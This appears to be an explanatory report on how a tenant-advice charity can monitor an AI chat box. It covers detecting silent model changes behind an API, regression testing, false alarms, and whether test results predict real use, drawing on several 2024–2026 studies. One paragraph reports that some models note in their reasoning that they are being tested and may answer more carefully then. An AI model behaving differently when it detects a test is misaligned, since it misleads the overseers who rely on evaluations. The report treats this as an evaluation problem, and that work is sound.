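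The replies suggest that the fall reflects a narrower change than a loss of mathematical ability. The prompt asked the model to think step by step. The March version did so, in replies averaging 638 characters, but the June version's replies averaged four. Without that instruction, accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%. The June version also called nearly every number composite, and half the numbers in the test were prime. On a test of only composite numbers, it would have scored almost 100%.

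A user therefore needs to check both whether the distribution of outputs has changed and whether performance on their own task has got worse. A model can phrase everything differently and still give equally good advice, or change very little overall but get one important deadline wrong. Tests for a changed distribution require few resources and no answer key, so users can run them often, but they can tell whether a change matters only by applying their own pass rules.

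### Comparing samples of outputs

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the first problem as a comparison of two samples. To find out whether an endpoint has changed over time, a tester would proceed as follows:

1. Choose 20 to 25 prompts and save about ten outputs for each, at a temperature that allows variation.
2. Later, collect the same number again with identical settings.
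3. Score the similarity of every pair of outputs to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same character.
4. Check whether outputs from the same date resemble each other more than outputs from different dates.

If $\bar{k}_{11}$ and $\bar{k}_{22}$ are the average similarities within the two samples and $\bar{k}_{12}$ is the average between them, the distance is

$$D = \bar{k}_{11} + \bar{k}_{22} - 2\,\bar{k}_{12}$$

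Chance alone will make $D$ differ somewhat from zero, and a permutation test shows by how much. The tester pools the outputs, splits them at random into two groups, recalculates $D$, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If only 10 of the 1,000 random splits give a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.01.

In simulations with ten outputs per prompt, the median chance of detecting a change was 77.4%. The changes included quantisation and watermarking, which subtly alters a model's choice of words so that others can recognise its text. The researchers then compared 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models with the weights that Meta had published, and 11 differed. One company's version of a small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 was. These results date from summer 2024 and say little about the same companies now. (Liang co-founded Together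 AI, one of the nine companies tested, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers did not share the work with any of the companies before publishing it.)

The similarity score does not measure meaning. "30 April" and "25 April" match in six of eight positions, though a tenant could lose five days because of the difference. Adding "Well," at the start of a reply shifts every later character but doesn't change the meaning. On a set of programming tasks, Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

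### Tracking the probability of one token

Log-probability tracking, the method of Chauvin and colleagues, needs much less text. Some endpoints return the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens along with each reply. The tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token of output, and records these values. After several repeats on each of two dates, the tester averages the values for each token and calculates

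$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

where $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the average log-probabilities of token $i$ on the two dates and $n$ is the number of tokens. A permutation test then gives a p-value, as before. The letter "x" has nothing to do with housing law, but that doesn't matter much, because further training usually changes all of a model's weights. Gao and colleagues had found that training a model on computer code detectably changed how it continued passages from Wikipedia.

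The researchers queried 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. With so many comparisons, an ordinary significance threshold would have raised constant false alarms. They therefore reported a change only when $S$ was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on models with openly published weights, and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Such a strict threshold must have missed smaller changes.

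Nobody confirmed the 37 suspected changes. The researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two said they could not share details, though one of these added that it makes changes regularly.

The main drawback is that few endpoints return log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many vendors' models, 23% of the endpoints that responded returned them.

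### Finding inputs on the border

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, need only the output tokens. They look for "border inputs", prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. If the scores of the two tokens differ by $\delta$ and the temperature is $T$, the leading token's share of the probability is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\delta/T}}$$

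Suppose two tokens have exactly equal logits, which then change to differ by 0.01. At temperature 1, the leading token's share rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take a huge sample to notice. At temperature 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so the other token almost never appears.

To find border inputs, the tester sends many one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps any that produce more than one first token. The tester samples each of these prompts 50 times as a reference, then checks them regularly with three new samples. When two tokens are equally likely, three samples will be identical 25% of the time, so the researchers averaged over five prompts where they could and counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. They found eight such changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days.

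Border inputs were found on about three-quarters of 131 endpoints. The method fails when a model's reasoning is hidden, because the tester can't see the first token. Many current models also reject or ignore the temperature setting, so the method may not work on the charity's endpoint.

### Average and occasional loss

An endpoint can be slightly wrong all the time, or usually right but occasionally far off. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, August 2026), a paper from the technology company Tencent, measures these two kinds of error separately by comparing an endpoint with a trusted reference.

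For average loss, they send the endpoint 12 fixed prompts many times and compare the share $q_i$ of each answer with the reference's probability $p_i$ for it, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

If the reference gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30%, while the endpoint gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.087. For extreme loss, the endpoint writes 20 sequences of 500 tokens. The test measures how unlikely each token is under the reference model, compared with the normal level for that model, and then uses the sequences with the largest average deviation.

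The tests covered DeepSeek's own service and six other companies that host its model. All six differed from the reference in average loss, even after correction for multiple comparisons, but DeepSeek's own service did not. The companies ranked differently by average loss than by their most extreme sequences. Aliyun had by far the largest average loss (0.57), but its most extreme sequence deviated less than DeepSeek's own. DigitalOcean had the most extreme sequences but one of the smallest average losses (0.125).

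Neither measure was closely related to accuracy on GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions, though with only seven services, only a strong link would be detectable. On programming tasks, DigitalOcean's pass rate was 82.6% for the quarter of tasks with the fewest calls to the model and 13.6% for the quarter with the most. Occasional large deviations might explain the difference, but long tasks are usually harder anyway, and the researchers treat the result as exploratory.

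The method requires a trusted reference that reveals its probabilities, which rules out many closed models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only text from the reference. The tester repeatedly asks two endpoints to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, and compares how often each option comes up. In trials with 16 models, including recent ones such as Claude Sonnet 5.5, the test usually detected when one had replaced another. Changing the settings could also trigger an alarm when the model had not changed, so a charity that edits its own instructions must collect a new reference sample.

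| Method | Main requirement | Reported cost | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing samples of outputs | About ten saved outputs per prompt | Under $1 per audit | Gao and colleagues |
| Log-probability tracking | An endpoint that returns log-probabilities | About $0.14 per endpoint a year, hourly | Chauvin and colleagues |
| Border inputs | Temperature near zero and a visible first token | About $2.20 a year, hourly, at the same token prices | Chauvin and colleagues |
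| Average and extreme loss | A trusted reference that reveals probabilities | 600 one-token requests and 20 long sequences | Wu and colleagues |
| Choices from a short list | Text from a trusted reference | $0.003–0.048 per 250 requests | Miao and colleagues |

The last two methods mainly suit customers who suspect a reseller is supplying a different model. The charity buys from one vendor, so it compares new outputs with its own earlier sample. It uses the choice questions, which need neither log-probabilities nor a temperature setting.

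### Rerunning the fixed core

Software engineers rerun old tests to check that what used to work still does, which they call regression testing. The charity can fairly compare its new results with the old ones only if it keeps the questions, contexts, settings and grading rules the same.

The number of replies it needs depends on the size of the fall it wants to detect. With a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from $p_1$ to $p_2$, the number of independent outputs on each side is roughly

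$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Detecting a fall in the pass rate from 90% to 80% takes about 200 test cases both before and after the change, and detecting a fall from 90% to 87% takes about 1,800. Small losses are therefore hard to find, even for vendors. Weeks of internal testing at Anthropic showed no loss from an instruction to keep replies short, but one of its evaluations later showed a 3% drop.

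The charity's 450 replies are worth only about 90 independent ones, because replies to the same question are correlated. Comparing each test case with its own earlier result still measures change fairly precisely, because differences in difficulty cancel out. If each test case was run five times at launch and once now, and the variances are as assumed earlier, the margin of error for the change in pass rate on these test cases is about ±1.8 percentage points. Within one context, which has only 50 replies, it is about ±5.3 points.

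These margins cover only the core questions. If five of the 50 questions go from always passing to always failing, the pass rate falls by ten points. The charity can be sure that something has changed, but the pass rate on tenants' new questions could have fallen by anywhere from about 2 to 18 points.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends first checking such a test on two samples from an unchanged model. They should show no difference beyond chance, and if they differ by more, something is wrong with the test. The charity can run this check on two of its five launch repeats. Kaplan also advises stating how large a change the test could have missed. If the pass rate has fallen by 1 point, with a margin of 1.8 points, the charity should report that a fall of up to 2.8 points is possible, not that nothing has changed.

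Kaplan trained two small open models on harmful medical and financial advice. In a preliminary run, the models became more self-interested and less willing to accept human oversight, but an overall score across seven kinds of behaviour didn't change, which is a good reason for the charity to look at each context separately. One of the models can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers hardly changed until 90% of the medical training examples were harmful, but with reasoning off they got steadily worse as the share grew. If a vendor lowers the default amount of reasoning, as Anthropic did in Claude Code, problems that an earlier test missed could appear. The charity should set the amount of reasoning itself where it can, and retest if it changes.

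The judge model is usually hosted too, so it can also change without notice. Each week the charity has it regrade 100 stored replies from the launch test. If the grades have shifted, an apparent change in the chat box may come from a change in the judge.

### False alarms

If the charity tests once a week at the 5% level and nothing changes, it should expect two or three false alarms a year. With 52 independent tests, the chance of at least one is 93%. Testing each of the nine contexts separately every week would produce about 23 false alarms a year, and staff would soon start to ignore them.

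The charity could use a stricter threshold. At the 0.1% level, the chance of a false alarm in 52 tests is about 5%, but detecting a fall from 90% to 80% then takes about 430 independent outputs on each side instead of 200. Keeping the 5% level and repeating the test immediately after an alarm needs fewer outputs. If the two results are independent, both tests will give false alarms 0.25% of the time, which makes the chance of this happening at least once in a year about 12%.

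They aren't fully independent, because the charity compares both with the same launch results. If the chat box happened to do unusually well in the launch test, every later week will look like a decline. The five repeats at launch make the baseline less dependent on luck.

Comparing each week only with the one before would avoid a lucky baseline but could miss a slow decline. Chauvin and colleagues suggest a method from factory quality control called CUSUM, which adds up small shortfalls until they pass a limit:

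$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + \text{expected rate} - \text{observed rate} - k)$$

The allowance $k$ absorbs ordinary variation. Suppose the charity expects 90%, sets $k$ at 2 points and raises an alarm when the total exceeds 8. Three weeks in a row at 85% would bring the total to 9, although each week alone might not look alarming.

A single confirmed wrong leaving date still sends all questions about dates to an adviser, whether or not the system has changed.

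### Pinned versions and forced replacements

When Kirgis and colleagues tested the alias "gpt-5-chat-latest" twice, two months apart, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour reversed. Users can reduce the risk of such changes by pinning a version, which means requesting a dated release instead of an alias.

Pinning also postpones improvements, and it ends when the vendor withdraws the old version. Some vendors then return an error, which a customer will notice. Others keep the old name working but send its requests to a different model. Together AI, for example, announced in its public log that it was redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer one with 14 billion parameters. That entry matched one of the eight changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected. A customer who hadn't read the log could have used the new model without knowing it.

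If the contract gives the charity a period when both the old and new versions are available, it should run the whole suite on each and compare the results question by question. The new version may need different instructions. For example, GPT-4's June version no longer responded to the request to think step by step. The charity should use its development questions to adjust the instructions before the final comparison.

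### When to repeat the full test

The full test takes too much grading to repeat after every alarm, so the charity decides in advance what each event requires:

| Event | What the charity does |
|---|---|
| The choice questions show a change | Reruns the core at once; carries on if results hold in every context |
| The pass rate falls in any context and a rerun confirms it | Sends the affected questions to advisers, then repeats the full test before restoring them |
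| The vendor announces a new model, or the version identifier changes | Repeats the full test, before the switch if possible |
| The charity rewrites its instructions or changes its leaflet search | Repeats the full test |
| The charity corrects one leaflet | Reruns the questions that use it, then the core |
| Housing law changes | Corrects the reference answers and leaflets, then reruns every affected question |
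| A new group starts using the chat box | Adds contexts for that group and tests those |

After confirming a fall in the pass rate, the charity sends the vendor the failed questions with the old and new replies, request numbers and times. The vendor may be unable or unwilling to explain what happened, but the charity can keep the affected questions with its advisers without an explanation. It shouldn't return them to the AI just because the pass rate recovers the following week, since faults that depend on traffic can come and go, as Anthropic's did. It waits until the full test has passed with repeats spread over several days.

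## How well test results predict behaviour in use

If the charity's chat box meets every threshold, the staff know that one product, in one week, followed their rules on 60 questions in nine contexts. They can use statistics to extend that result to similar questions and contexts, within a margin of error. If they decide to launch, they are also assuming that tenants will send messages like those in the suite, and that a passing reply will lead tenants to do the right thing. They can't support either assumption by analysing the 2,700 outputs.

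### Where the inference can fail

Some tenants will write in contexts that nobody tested. If a share $u$ of real messages falls outside the tested contexts, and the pass rate is $p$ inside them and $q$ outside, the overall pass rate is

$$P = (1-u)\,p + u\,q$$

The charity has measured $p$ but knows nothing about $q$. If the pass rate is 95% inside the tested contexts and 15% of messages fall outside them, the overall pass rate could be from 81% to 96%. More repeats or more questions in the same nine contexts would not narrow that range.

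End users may also behave differently from the people who wrote the test, especially by leaving out information. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* found that older models did worse when they received facts gradually. Newer models still have a related weakness. In *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), ten models, including Grok 4.6 and GLM 5.2, diagnosed 91.0% of medical cases correctly when they had the complete case, but 74.2% when they had to gather the evidence step by step. Accuracy was 86.5% with evidence selected after the diagnosis was known. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from choosing the wrong evidence, though each model was tested on only 63 to 92 cases. The charity counts a reply that asks for a missing fact as a pass, so it also needs test cases that supply the fact and check the next reply.

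How people use the chat box can change after launch. If it gets a reputation for quick answers, landlords may start using it, or tenants may start asking about repairs and benefits. The charity's weekly test would miss this because its questions stay fixed, so the charity also needs to monitor real use, as *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends.

The model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Developers and outside evaluators have reported that some models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are being tested. If a model answers more carefully when it detects a test, its pass rate will overstate how well it answers tenants. It is unclear how much this matters for everyday questions about housing law. The charity can write some questions both in tidy exam style and as a tenant would send them, and require the same advice for both. It can also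 compare its test pass rate with the pass rate on similar real messages, although a gap could have other causes.

### An experiment with medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models did alone with how well people did when using them. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario.

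The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home. Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios, choosing a course of action and listing the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 responses.

Given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as these participants, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs. A hospital that had tested only the models would have expected a large benefit that the participants did not get.

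Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used the data to divide the fall in naming conditions into steps:

| How the case reached the model, and whose answer counted | Relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Doctors' full description; the model's answer | 95% |
| Patients' own words in one message; the model's answer | 83% |
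| Patients' own words over a conversation; the model's answer | 64% |
| Conversation with a participant; the participant's final answer | 34% |

A better test of the model could have revealed the first 31 points of the fall by using patients' own words and whole conversations. Only a test with people could have revealed the other 30. (The split between the first two steps depends on the order in which the analysis takes them.)

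The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message left out information the model needed, and participants added symptoms later in only seven of these. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of conversations, but participants often left it out of their final answers. The wording of messages also affected the advice. Two participants described symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was told to seek emergency care.

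Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted the participants' results. The models' scores on 236 exam questions about the same conditions were largely uncorrelated with those results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% but participants using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. The researchers then replaced the participants with simulated patients, who named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right action or all chose a wrong one, whereas real people varied. The simulated patients' success at naming conditions was unrelated to that of real people, which is another reason for the charity to use simulated tenants only for finding failures.

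The participants were paid volunteers without real symptoms, and the three models date from 2024. Part of the drop in the last step of the table may be because the models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average while participants listed 1.3, and a longer list is more likely to include a relevant condition. A leaving date is probably easier to pass on than a diagnosis, so less information might be lost with a chat box for tenants. Current models may also be better at asking for missing facts, but better exam scores wouldn't be evidence of that, since the 2024 models already named a relevant condition in nearly every case on their own.

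### Three kinds of test in NIST's ARIA pilot

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which NIST's ARIA programme tried several kinds of test on the same seven applications from five organisations. The applications planned trips, planned meals or discussed television series without giving away the plot.

In model testing, a script sent a fixed set of prompts. The prompts NIST (2025) published for the meal planner include requests for hamburgers and hot dogs for someone with a nut allergy, for someone with coeliac disease, and with the instruction "the more raw, the better". In red teaming, people tried to make the applications break their rules. In field testing, people used the applications for their own realistic purposes, such as planning a meal they might cook. Annotators assessed the conversations, and the red teamers and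 field testers also filled in questionnaires.

*Branching Out* (2025) gives results for three applications, based on 196 annotated sessions and the opinions of 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. The scores run from 0 to 10, and higher means more risk that the application is invalid or unreliable.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
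| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The scripted test raised the most concern about the meal planner, which caused field testers little trouble, and less about the television guide, which they found unhelpful and incomplete. *Branching Out* suggests possible explanations for the meal planner's results. Users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the application may have handled scripted single prompts badly, or the prompts may not have resembled real use.

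The pilot can't show which explanation is right. The scores have no margins of error, the meal planner's 6.30 comes from a small sample, and each kind of test combined a different set of questions into its score. NIST also warns against comparing the applications with each other, since each used a different model for a different task. The pilot does show that a user who runs only one kind of test can be misled in either direction.

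### Whether a higher score means a better result

Companies with many customers can check their tests against A/B tests, which give a new version to randomly chosen customers while the others keep the old one. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), about a tool that suggests code as programmers type, reports that scores from tests before release did not perfectly predict results with customers. One reason is that customers also react to the software around the model. When the tool stopped repeating suggestions that programmers had ignored, dismissed suggestions per user fell by 22.4%. The model had not changed, so testing it alone would not have shown this drop.

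Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, a paper from Spotify, works out what a company has to know before it can skip the live experiment. Good agreement between its graders and people isn't enough. The company needs a record of past changes that shows how well differences in test scores predicted differences in outcomes. If both follow a bell curve, a change that moves the test score by $x$ has this probability of doing no good:

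$$\Pr(\text{no benefit} \mid x) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{v}}\right)$$

Here $m(x)$ is the improvement predicted from past changes, $v$ is the variance around it, and $\Phi$ gives the area under the bell curve to the left of a value. In Schultzberg's worked example of a customer-support system, true test effects explain 60% of the variation in true outcomes, which is a strong link. Even so, a change that raises the test score by one percentage point has about a 33% chance of not helping customers, and a three-point rise has about a 10% chance.

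In practice, the link between test results and behaviour in use can be much weaker. Schultzberg found only a weak relationship between test scores and readers' behaviour in 183 past experiments from the website Upworthy, even though both were measured precisely. The decision rule sent every change to a live experiment. In *A/B Agent* (2026), however, a judge model's overall scores for proposed business strategies correlated at 0.67 with the results of live experiments. Neither case is close to legal advice, and the difference between them suggests that each organisation has to measure the link for its own kind of change.

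The charity has no record of past changes, so if new instructions raise its pass rate from 93% to 95%, it has little reason to believe that more tenants will keep their homes as a result. It doesn't need a live experiment, though, to know that giving a tenant the wrong court deadline is harmful.

### Checking each answer when someone uses it

*Comment of Finale Doshi-Velez and Elena L. Glassman* (2024), a submission to NIST by two Harvard computer scientists, argues that testing in advance can't give users confidence in a large language model. There are too many possible inputs and outputs to cover, and what counts as a good output often depends on the goals and values of the person asking. A bad result in an early test is still a reason for doubt. The submission concludes that people must check outputs each time they use the system, and that its designers should make this easy. For example,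 a system that answers questions could link to its sources, and one that summarises documents could show what it left out.

Pollsters can estimate the views of millions of voters from about a thousand, because the precision of a random sample depends mainly on its own size. The number of possible inputs is therefore not a problem in itself. The harder problem is that nobody can draw a random sample of next year's messages. How serious this is depends on how closely those messages will resemble last year's. Doshi-Velez and Glassman accept that enough testing could justify confidence in a narrow, repetitive use, such as summarising clinical notes for one hospital department. Answering questions about eviction notices under one country's law is closer to that use than to summarising any document.

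Their second reason also applies to only part of the charity's work. A tenant's values don't affect the deadline for answering court papers, but they do affect whether to fight an eviction or negotiate more time to move. The charity can test answers about matters like deadlines in advance and leave decisions that depend on values to a conversation with an adviser.

Even if advance tests can't give users confidence in every future answer, they can rule out a bad system and show in which contexts a system is weak, so that people can spend their limited checking time there. Those checks help only if the people doing them are good at finding errors.

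### How reliably people catch errors

The medical experiment gives little reason to expect the public to catch a model's wrong answers. Of the conditions the models suggested, 34.0% were relevant, compared with 38.7% of those participants listed at the end, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. Tenants ask the charity because they don't know the law, so they are in a similar position.

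Experts don't always make good use of AI either. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which a language model improved physicians' diagnoses only marginally. In both, the AI alone did better than the experts who used it, so the experts must have overruled some correct answers. Raman and colleagues describe a 2026 trial by Abaluck and colleagues in which health workers liked notes written with a model's help and reconsidered which tests to order, but did not get better at giving tests to the patients who needed them.

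These studies measured decisions, not how many errors people noticed. The ARIA pilot provides some more direct evidence on whether people notice errors. Field testers of the television guide gave it a risk score of 0.0 for revealing spoilers, while annotators who read the field-test conversations gave it 3.26 for breaking its rules. The annotators also counted cases where it withheld permitted information, so the scores aren't fully comparable. But a person who hasn't seen a series may not recognise a spoiler, just as a tenant may not recognise a wrong deadline.

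Checking an output can also take nearly as long as doing the work. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) describes a seven-day pilot in which 22 radiologists used a model through ten fixed prompts. They rated its assignment of diagnostic codes at a median of 9.0 for clinical potential but only 3.5 for time saved, because checking a code took nearly as long as looking it up.

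The charity therefore tests how well its advisers catch wrong replies before relying on their checks. It mixes 20 wrong replies from earlier tests into a batch of drafts that will not go to tenants and counts how many the advisers catch. If they catch 18, the 95% interval for their true rate runs from 70% to 97%. If they catch only 70% and the chat box gets 5% of its drafts wrong, 1.5% of tenants would still receive a wrong reply. For deadlines, advisers work out the date themselves before they see the draft, so that a plausible wrong date can't influence them.

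### From results to a decision

Suppose the charity's test gave these results:

| Rule | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving date | Confirmed failures in contexts of several kinds | Reject the chat box for this use; advisers answer |
| Last day to answer court papers | No failures | An adviser checks every reply |
| Keep paying rent | Met 98% except in the three contexts with a long document | The chat box answers, but an adviser checks if there is a document |
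| When to call an adviser | Met 90% in every context | The chat box answers |

An adviser checks the replies about court papers because finding no failures on so few questions doesn't rule out a failure rate of several per cent. Replies about rent might also include an unrequested leaving date, so a program holds back any reply that contains a date until an adviser has read it.

The charity can restrict the chat box by context only where its software can recognise the context. The software can easily detect a long document, but it can't reliably tell whether a tenant is wrong about the law or whether the writer is a relative. If the chat box had failed on rent questions mainly when tenants held wrong beliefs, advisers would have had to check every reply about rent, or the charity would have had to reject the chat box for that subject too.

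Next, for a month, the chat box drafts a reply to each of 400 emailed enquiries. The advisers answer the enquiries as usual without seeing the drafts, then grade the drafts afterwards. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this kind of "shadow deployment" for high-risk uses because it exposes a system to real work without putting anyone at risk. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) suggests a similar silent trial for judge models, since one that works well in one hospital may not in another. The charity therefore also compares its judge's grades with the advisers'.

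Of the 400 enquiries, 60 fit none of the tested contexts. Some include a photograph of the notice, for example, and others mix two languages. The chat box passes on 48 of these 60 (80%) and on 95% of the rest, so the overall pass rate is about 93%. The charity now has an estimate of the unknown $q$, and it adds the new kinds of message to its test suite.

A silent run can't show what tenants do with a reply, because they never see it. The charity therefore gives invented cases to 30 volunteers who have rented homes, lets them use the chat box, and asks what they would do next and by when. Another 30 get the same cases but only the leaflets. Groups this small can reveal only large differences, and a session in an office differs from ordinary use. In *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab*, Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed four of their own user studies and found that participants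 fell back on habits from familiar software, and that it was often hard to tell whether a problem came from the interface or the model. The charity keeps full transcripts so that its advisers can look for the cause of any problem.

The charity then releases the chat box in stages. In the first month, an adviser approves every reply. After that, the chat box replies directly to a random tenth of visitors on subjects the charity has cleared, and the others get the existing service. Two weeks later, staff phone some people from both groups to ask what they did, since a tenant may be pleased with a reply and still miss a deadline. If the tenants who used the chat box did at least as well as the others, the charity opens it to everyone.

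Advisers also read 60 randomly chosen conversations a week, which takes about two hours at two minutes each. If they find no serious error in the first week, they can rule out a rate above about 5%. After ten weeks without one, they can rule out a rate above 0.5%, if neither the system nor its use has changed. The sample must include the subjects that look safest. Schultzberg points out that once an organisation releases changes on test results alone, it stops collecting the outcomes it would need to notice that those results no longer predict outcomes as they did.

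Tenants' ratings can't replace this sample. Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, studied a language model built into the patient records of an academic medical center. Clinicians gave a thumbs up or down in only 1,196 of 74,729 interactions, or 1.6%. Residents (doctors in training) used the system often but rated answers far less readily than nurses did. The ratings still helped predict which answers clinicians would reject. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, predictions from the question alone scored 0.618, and adding the clinician's role, the department and the model raised this to 0.719. Rejection is not the same as error, but the charity could similarly use its advisers' corrections to choose conversations to read in addition to the random ones.

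The charity also tracks how often advisers change the drafts they check. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) recommends a similar check for a hospital's sepsis alarm, using records of when clinicians overrode its alerts to find out whether they had begun to ignore them. If the charity's advisers change fewer drafts each month, the chat box may have improved or the advisers may have stopped reading carefully. The charity can find out which by planting a few wrong drafts and removing them before anything reaches a tenant. If the advisers miss several, they write those replies themselves until the charity finds a better way to check.
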